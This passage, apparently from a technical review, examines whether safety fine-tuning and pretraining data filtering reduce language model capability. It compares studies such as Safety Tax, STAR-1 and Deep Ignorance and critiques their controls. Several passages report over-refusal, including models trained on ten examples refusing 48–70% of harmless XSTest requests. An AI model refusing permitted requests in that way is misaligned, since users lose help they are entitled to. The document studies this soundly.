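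### Dose, order, type and size

A three-arm experiment tests one amount and kind of safety data, at one point in one model's training. The measured loss in capability can differ if any of these changes.

A dose series repeats the experiment with different amounts of safety data. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100, 300 and 600 examples from DirectRefusal, and its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number rose. In another series they kept the total at 600 and replaced a growing share with reworded examples, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series appear to include a run on 600 original examples, but the model scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. A different sample of examples or a different random seed could explain the gap, so a dose series needs repeated runs. It also needs a comparison run on neutral data at each dose, because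 forgetting can grow with the amount of training.

Huang and colleagues put safety training last, after the model had learned to reason, so no later training could repair the damage. Developers can instead mix safety material into an earlier stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding texts about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, which had a marginal effect on general ability. Testing the effect of mixed-in material takes more computing, because no checkpoint exists from just before the safety training. The tester has to run the whole stage twice, once with the safety material and once with neutral material in its place.

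The wording of safety examples can affect how much reasoning ability a model loses, even when the lesson is the same. Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own style before training on them. Average safety was nearly the same (96.3%, versus 99.5% with the originals), but the model lost about 9 points of reasoning accuracy instead of 39. Much of the original loss therefore seems to come from the examples' unfamiliar style, though a developer who tested only the originals would have attributed it to safety itself.

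**Size.** A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. To compare sizes, the tester needs to run the same benchmarks with several seeds at each size. Xie and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, but replaced one of the four reasoning benchmarks to save compute, so the average losses at the two sizes aren't directly comparable.

### The trade-off curve

Two safety methods are hard to compare if one makes the model safer than the other. A dose series solves this by showing what each level of safety costs. These numbers are invented, except that the middle row continues the worked example:

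| Safety examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Capability cost against equal neutral data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 3.0 |

Plotted on a graph, these results form a trade-off curve. The curve gets steeper here, because going from 95% to 97% loses another 1.9 points, more than the total loss up to 95%. Suppose a rival method reaches 97% with a loss of 1.5 points. That is half of what this method loses at the same level of safety, though it is more than the 1.1 points this method loses with 1,000 examples, at a lower level of safety.

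The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option beats on safety or ability without doing worse on the other. A developer whose model is below the frontier can improve safety without giving up any ability, but once the model is on the frontier, more of one means less of the other. Refusals of harmless requests need their own column in the results, because a model can score 97% on safety by refusing almost everything.

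Each value on the curve has a margin of error. With three seeds per arm and the same standard deviation as before, the drops of 0.3 and 1.1 points would be impossible to tell apart.

### Young's geometric account

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why such curves have their shape. As a model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Training moves the point, and a budget B limits how far. Moving it in the safety direction makes the model safer, and moving it in a capability's direction improves that capability.

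The trade-off then depends on the angle α between the two directions. For a given change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety is

safety gain = capability change × cos α + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space of capabilities. With a single capability, this is cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. It is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie on the same line.

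In two dimensions, safety can point east and the capability can point in any direction on the map. The table sets B to 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change if training moves straight towards safety | Safety gain if capability stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

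When the directions that improve safety and capability are 120° apart, moving straight towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability. A slightly different route gains 0.87 units of safety and loses no capability, so only the last 0.13 units require giving up capability. This would explain a curve that starts flat and gets steeper.

The name "tax rate" is misleading because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, even though safety training improves the capability at 60° and harms it at 120°. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's formula that is true only at 180°. The rate is also 1 at 0°, where safety and capability rise together. Safety training harms the capability only when the angle is more than 90°, so anyone who measures the rate should report the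 angle too.

The theory makes a testable prediction about model size. Some overlap between safety and a capability may exist only because a small model has to fit many features into limited space, and this overlap should shrink as models grow. Other overlap may come from the task itself, as in Young's example of persuasive writing, which draws on much the same skills as manipulation. The loss of capability from this second kind of overlap should remain at any size.

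Young doesn't test the theory on a model, and presents its fit with earlier findings as illustration rather than evidence. If models don't represent safety and capability as straight directions, the angles may not predict the trade-off. The analysis also covers only small changes, because the directions may shift as training changes the model further. It may therefore not apply well to a case like DirectRefusal, where reasoning accuracy fell by 39 points. It also describes the best possible case, whereas some of the changes made in real training can help neither safety nor capability.

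### What outsiders can do

People outside the company usually can't retrain its model, but they have other options. The table starts with the most informative.

| What an outsider can do | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Rerun an open recipe with the safety data and with neutral data in its place | The effect of that safety data in that recipe |
| Train an open model further on safety data and on neutral data | The effect of extra safety training on that model |
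| Switch one setting or filter on and off with the same weights | The effect of that part of the product |
| Compare published checkpoints from successive stages | When a score changed, but not which ingredient changed it |
| Compare two released versions of a closed model | Whether there was a decline |

A well-funded university could rerun a training recipe. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller *Tulu 3* model took six hours on 32 graphics chips, so two arms with three seeds each would take about 1,150 chip-hours. The result would hold for that model and data, but would be only indirect evidence about a commercial model with a different recipe.

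*Represented but misread* (2026) lists three models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints to see whether training a model to reason makes it less safe. On one test, the final reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.9% for the final chat version. Both came from the same base model, but their training also differed in data and objectives, so Latif and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Comparing capability scores from the same checkpoints would have the same limit.

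They also tested Qwen3 models with thinking turned on and off. This isolates the effect of that setting, because the weights stay the same, but it can't show what any stage of training did.

A further problem with comparing a base model to its finished version is that the finished one normally runs with a chat template the base model never saw. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, found that this mismatch made one measure of alignment's effect on internal activity two to four times too large in three models. Testing both models with and without the template helps separate the template's effect from that of training.

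Developers sometimes report that safety training reduced a model's performance. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from Meta, says that the final training stage traded some benchmark performance for safety and self-identification. This is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but because the stage taught both at once, only a run without the safety examples could show how much of the loss those examples caused.

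## What controlled studies have found about the cost of safety training

Published measurements of the alignment tax range from a loss of 39 points to a gain of about one. All the large losses come from experiments that fine-tune open models on about 1,000 examples, and the size of these losses depends heavily on the data, the starting model and the test setup.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The first measurements were made on models that are now long out of date. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, reported lower scores on several language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning made these drops smaller but didn't remove them all. In the same year, Anthropic found that human-feedback training lowered small models' scores on many tests, but models with 13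 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after human-feedback training on multiple-choice exam questions. It averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Lin and colleagues then found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Their remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after the training:

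new weight = (1 − a) × weight before + a × weight after

When a is 0.5, the new model is halfway between the two. Young reports that this gave the best trade-off of the methods compared.

All four studies tested preference training as a whole, which rewards helpful answers and a pleasant style as well as refusals. Such training can make a model somewhat worse at translation even if it includes no harmful requests, so these results don't show how much safety training itself reduces a model's abilities.

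### Large losses in *Safety Tax*

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, s1.1, LIMO and one from DeepSeek, on safety data alone. All three started from the same Qwen model but learned to reason from different data. For each model, the researchers used 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is just the sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons about the request for several paragraphs before it answers.

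These are the results for s1.1:

| Score (%) | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 mathematics problems) | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA (198 science questions) | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average reasoning score | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

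DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered s1.1's reasoning average by 30.9 points, to below the 40.8% that the original Qwen model averaged before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average by 7.1 points.

For the other two models, the team reports only GPQA scores. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek's score by 15.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6, while SafeChain lowered them by 1.0 and 8.1. With 198 questions, the standard error of each change is about 3.5 points. The DirectRefusal losses are too large to be noise from the choice of questions, but DeepSeek's one-point loss under SafeChain, a difference of two questions, could be.

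After training on SafeChain, LIMO scored 8.1 points lower on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the result is hard to describe as trading capability for safety. Further training of any kind might have caused the same damage, and the study did not train a comparison model on neutral data to check.

Huang and colleagues also report only one training run per condition and don't say how often the models refused reasoning questions. A model trained on DirectRefusal may refuse mathematics problems too, and those refusals would count as errors.

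Xie and colleagues later nearly repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, using the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. After training, their model scored 35.4% on GPQA, as in the first study. It scored 74.4% on MATH500, compared with 48.8% in the first study, although the starting scores were only a point apart. Both studies found a large loss, but a different random seed or harness evidently changed the size of the MATH500 loss by more than 25 points.

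### Small losses in STAR-1

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training raised safety scores by an average of 40.0 points and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1 points. The team started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and cut them to 41,000 by removing near-duplicates. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then wrote an answer to each, with reasoning that referred to a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria, and 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The team chose 1,000 of these for training, keeping a balance of topics and sources.

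The five models they trained had all learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers:

| Parameters (billions) | Safety before and after (%) | Reasoning before and after (%) | Change in reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.8, 90.3 | 44.2, 43.0 | −1.2 |
| 7 | 45.4, 93.3 | 60.4, 57.4 | −3.0 |
| 8 | 55.7, 94.6 | 56.3, 55.2 | −1.1 |
| 14 | 64.5, 95.6 | 70.2, 68.8 | −1.4 |
| 32 | 68.4, 96.1 | 74.8, 76.1 | +1.3 |

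The reasoning score is an equally weighted average of five benchmarks, so the 30 questions of AIME count as much as the 12,000 of MMLU-Pro. By the rule for paired comparisons, each change has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average change across the five models has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.7. The gain at 32 billion parameters could also easily be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro alone, which is much more precise, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +1.2 points and averaged +0.2.

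The results therefore rule out losses anywhere near as large as those from DirectRefusal for these models, but they can't distinguish a small loss from none. Like *Safety Tax*, the study has no comparison group trained on neutral data, no repeated training runs and no count of refusals on the reasoning tests.

### Why the two studies disagree

Xie and colleagues trained a different model, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, on the STAR-1 data, and its average reasoning score fell by 17.1 points. They also used a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights.

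| Safety data | Model | Learning rate | Change in average reasoning score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek 7B | 0.00001 | −3.0 |
| STAR-1 | s1.1 7B | 0.00005 | −17.1 |
| SafeChain (1,000 examples) | DeepSeek 7B | 0.00001 | +0.2 |
| SafeChain (1,000 examples) | s1.1 32B | 0.00005 | −7.1 |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1 7B | 0.00005 | −39.3 |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1 32B | 0.00005 | −30.9 |

The amount of data explains little, because every run in the table used about 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also trained two small models on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, and reasoning fell by only about a point more than it did with 1,000. The quality of the data also explains little. When Wang and colleagues replaced their best examples with lower-scoring ones, average safety fell by about 12 points, but reasoning hardly changed. The quality of STAR-1 also didn't prevent s1.1's reasoning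 from getting worse.

Training on refusals without reasoning accounts for much of the damage in *Safety Tax*. Replacing DirectRefusal with SafeChain, at the same learning rate and with the same number of examples, cut the loss on s1.1 from 30.9 points to 7.1. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which started at about 56% on GPQA in both studies, shows the same pattern. STAR-1 raised its score by 5.0 points, SafeChain lowered it by 1.0 and DirectRefusal lowered it by 15.2, so only the data without reasoning had a clear effect.

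But training on data that contain reasoning can lower scores almost as much. Training on R1-ACT, a dataset in which the model works out what a request means and whether it is harmful, lowered the average score of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 by 36.7 points. Wang and colleagues made a version of STAR-1 with the reasoning removed, which could have helped show whether the reasoning makes a difference, but they published only its safety scores.

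That leaves the starting model, the learning rate and the harness. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and training on another 1,000 about a different subject may easily overwrite what they learned. DeepSeek's models had far more training in reasoning. A learning rate five times as high also makes overwriting more likely, but neither team tested the learning rate separately.

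The test harness may matter as much. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model scored 65.2% on MATH500 in Wang and colleagues' test. What appears to be the same model scored 19.2% in Xie and colleagues' test, which limited its thinking and answer to 5,000 tokens in total. Even before safety training, Xie and colleagues' s1.1 scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half of Qwen2.5 Instruct's score. Many of its answers were probably incomplete or in a form the grader couldn't use, so some of the 17-point loss may be a change in answer length or format.

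Training s1.1 and a DeepSeek model of the same size on STAR-1, each at both learning rates, would distinguish between two of these explanations. All four resulting models would have to answer the same questions in the same evaluation harness, with enough tokens to finish their answers.

### Ways to reduce the loss

Having the model rewrite the safety examples first, as Xie and colleagues did, also helped the larger s1.1. Its reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones. Safety was 97.0% with the originals and 93.9% with the rewritten examples. For the smaller s1.1, rewriting raised the reasoning average after R1-ACT training from 21.1% to 42.3%, but the gain with STAR-1 was only 3.4 points.

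One of their runs made the model safer without lowering its average reasoning score. It used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the rewritten examples, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98.7% on safety, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. It isn't clear why this run differed from the others. In the matching run on the original examples, the model became no safer and five of its eight scores were identical to the untrained model's, so the training in that run may have had no effect.

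Using less data is another option. Training on only ten examples raised the same model's safety from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues don't report how well these versions reasoned. The versions also refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

Wang and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Across two models, the acceptance rate for XSTest requests rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The average reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

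Other studies change the training method or the structure of the reasoning. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace unsafe answers to the structure of a model's reasoning and use 1,000 examples to change it. They report that the method makes models safer and carries over well to reasoning, question answering and summarization. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning on prompts of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. The studies by Huang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so the losses they found may not occur with reinforcement learning.

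### Filtering dangerous material from pretraining data

Developers can also make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. A filter that removes material on biological weapons is meant to lower the model's score on that subject, so only a lower score on other subjects counts as alignment tax.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they either removed documents using a list of keywords, or used the list to find suspicious documents and a small classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filter could be different for the last 50 billion tokens. The dangerous-biology score in the table is the average of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, on which guessing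 gives about 25%.

| Filter in main stage, then final stage | Dangerous biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords, keywords | 29.9 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, classifier | 30.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier, classifier | 30.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Classifier, keywords | 31.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Each of the four filters removed about nine or ten of the roughly 15 points above chance, which is strong evidence that filtering causes the intended loss. The evidence on unintended losses is weaker. MMLU scores fell by up to 1.8 points, but the test includes questions on virology and other biology, so part of that fall may be intended. Changes in the general average ranged from −0.5 to +1.8 points. Much of the largest gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which one filtered model scored 7 points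 higher than the unfiltered one.

Removing texts about pathogens is unlikely to improve that skill directly. The cause may be variation between training runs or the documents that replaced the missing ones. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, argues that the comparison allows causal claims because the models differ only in their training data. With one training run per filter, that argument holds for the ten-point loss in dangerous knowledge, but not for changes of a point or two in general ability.

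Anthropic has run a similar experiment on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with and one without material that a classifier had linked to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut accuracy above chance by a third.

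Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, though the mathematics results were noisy. These results come from one filter setting, chosen from several for its good trade-off, so they may be too favourable. More aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

More precise filters can reduce this damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Hiding individual medical words and passages did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences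 or the humanities. An unfiltered model could match their medical knowledge with about 1/7,000 of the training compute.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, repeated their smallest experiment with three random seeds. They trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories, leaving out certain topics. On the remaining topics, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model would with 96% of the compute, so the unintended loss in performance was equivalent to training with about 4% less compute. On stories about deadlines, one of the omitted topics, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model would with 65% of the compute.

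They also tested an alternative to filtering, in which separate parts of the network learn the sensitive subjects and the developer can switch those parts off. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed more of the unwanted ability as the models got larger, while the loss of ability in other subjects stayed small.

A removable part can reduce a model's performance even for people who are allowed to use that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method. With nothing switched off, the model had a compute penalty of 30% on biology and 3% on related subjects, though it did about 1% better on general knowledge.

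### How the studies compare

The table judges each study against the requirements for a causal test described earlier.

| Study and model size | Control arm | Runs per arm | Error bars | Refusals counted as errors? | Value as a causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32B | Starting model; no neutral data | One reported | None | Yes, number not given | Shows a large loss after training, but not that safety content caused it |
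| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B to 32B | Starting model; other safety data for two models | One reported | None | Yes, number not given | Excludes a large loss in these models, but not a small one |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B and 32B | Starting model; the same examples reworded | One reported | None | Yes, number not given | Good evidence that wording matters; no neutral data |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | Unfiltered data, same number of tokens | One | None for general tests | No refusal training | Strong for the intended loss, weak for small side effects |
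| Chen and colleagues, size undisclosed | Unfiltered data, same number of documents | One pair per setting described | Yes, for test scores | Multiple-choice and text-prediction tests | Good controls, but outsiders can't tell how far the result applies |
| Rathi and Radford, 61M to 1.8B | Unfiltered data | One model per setting described | None quoted for side effects | Not separately reported | Consistent across sizes, with a harmless substitute subject |
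| Roland and colleagues, 26M | Unfiltered data | Three | 90% intervals | Text-prediction test | Meets most requirements, but only on children's stories |

The filtering studies have better controls than the fine-tuning studies. Filtered and unfiltered models usually train on equal amounts of text, with ordinary documents replacing the dangerous ones in the filtered set. Fine-tuning a comparison model on neutral data would provide a similar control, but none of the three fine-tuning studies did this. Adding it to *Safety Tax* would have taken little compute, since training s1.1 on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips.

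### What developers have published about frontier models

None of these studies trains a current frontier model with and without its safety training, so they don't show whether safety training lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 by zero, one or five points. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest because it used a developer's own models and data, but it tested one filter on a model that Anthropic describes only as medium-sized. The GPT-4 exam comparison covered a frontier model of its time, but it didn't separate the effect of safety training from that of everything else the model learned from human feedback.

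Anthropic acknowledges that refusal training and classifiers are difficult to make robust without degrading performance on harmless requests. This concerns the service users receive, and it doesn't show that the underlying model has become less able.

The fine-tuning experiments are a poor substitute for a developer's ablation, because they add safety training last, in one short stage. Developers may also want protection against much more determined attacks than these experiments tested, and training for that could reduce the model's capabilities more.

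### Whether the tax is general or avoidable

The best evidence that safety training generally reduces performance is how often studies find losses. In *Safety Tax*, three models with different reasoning training all lost accuracy on GPQA after training on either kind of safety data. All three datasets that Xie and colleagues tried on their 7-billion-parameter model harmed its reasoning, and full fine-tuning on the rewritten versions still caused losses of 9 to 15 points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, but a definition can't prove that the loss always happens.

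Those who think safety training need not reduce ability can argue that the losses don't follow the amount of safety gained. If safety itself reduced ability, equally safe models should lose similar amounts. Xie and colleagues' three datasets all raised average safety to 98–100%, but reasoning scores fell by anywhere from 17 to 39 points. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model reached 96.1% safety with STAR-1 and had no measurable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

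These experiments may not settle whether safety training generally makes models less capable, because they may have tested an easy kind of safety. The Qwen model behind s1.1 already refused most harmful requests, and reasoning training had weakened that behavior. Ten examples may be enough to restore it, but teaching a new behavior may take more. Safety scores also depend on the test. After R1-ACT training, s1.1 handled an average of 98.4% of requests safely across three benchmarks, but gave harmful answers to 40.0% of requests on a fourth.

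The case that some loss of useful ability is unavoidable is stronger for dangerous knowledge, because facts about pathogens are also useful to vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford's finer filter reduced the side effect on biology, which suggests that some of the loss is avoidable, but they did not show that the side effect was zero. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists as unresolved whether filtering one subject can substantially harm ability in another.

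Those who say the large losses are avoidable have the better argument, because changing the wording, the data or the starting model removes most of these losses while keeping safety nearly the same. Neither side can yet show whether a loss of one or two points remains. If results vary between seeds as much as the earlier worked example assumed, detecting a one-point loss with 80% power would take about seven training runs per arm, more than any of these studies used.
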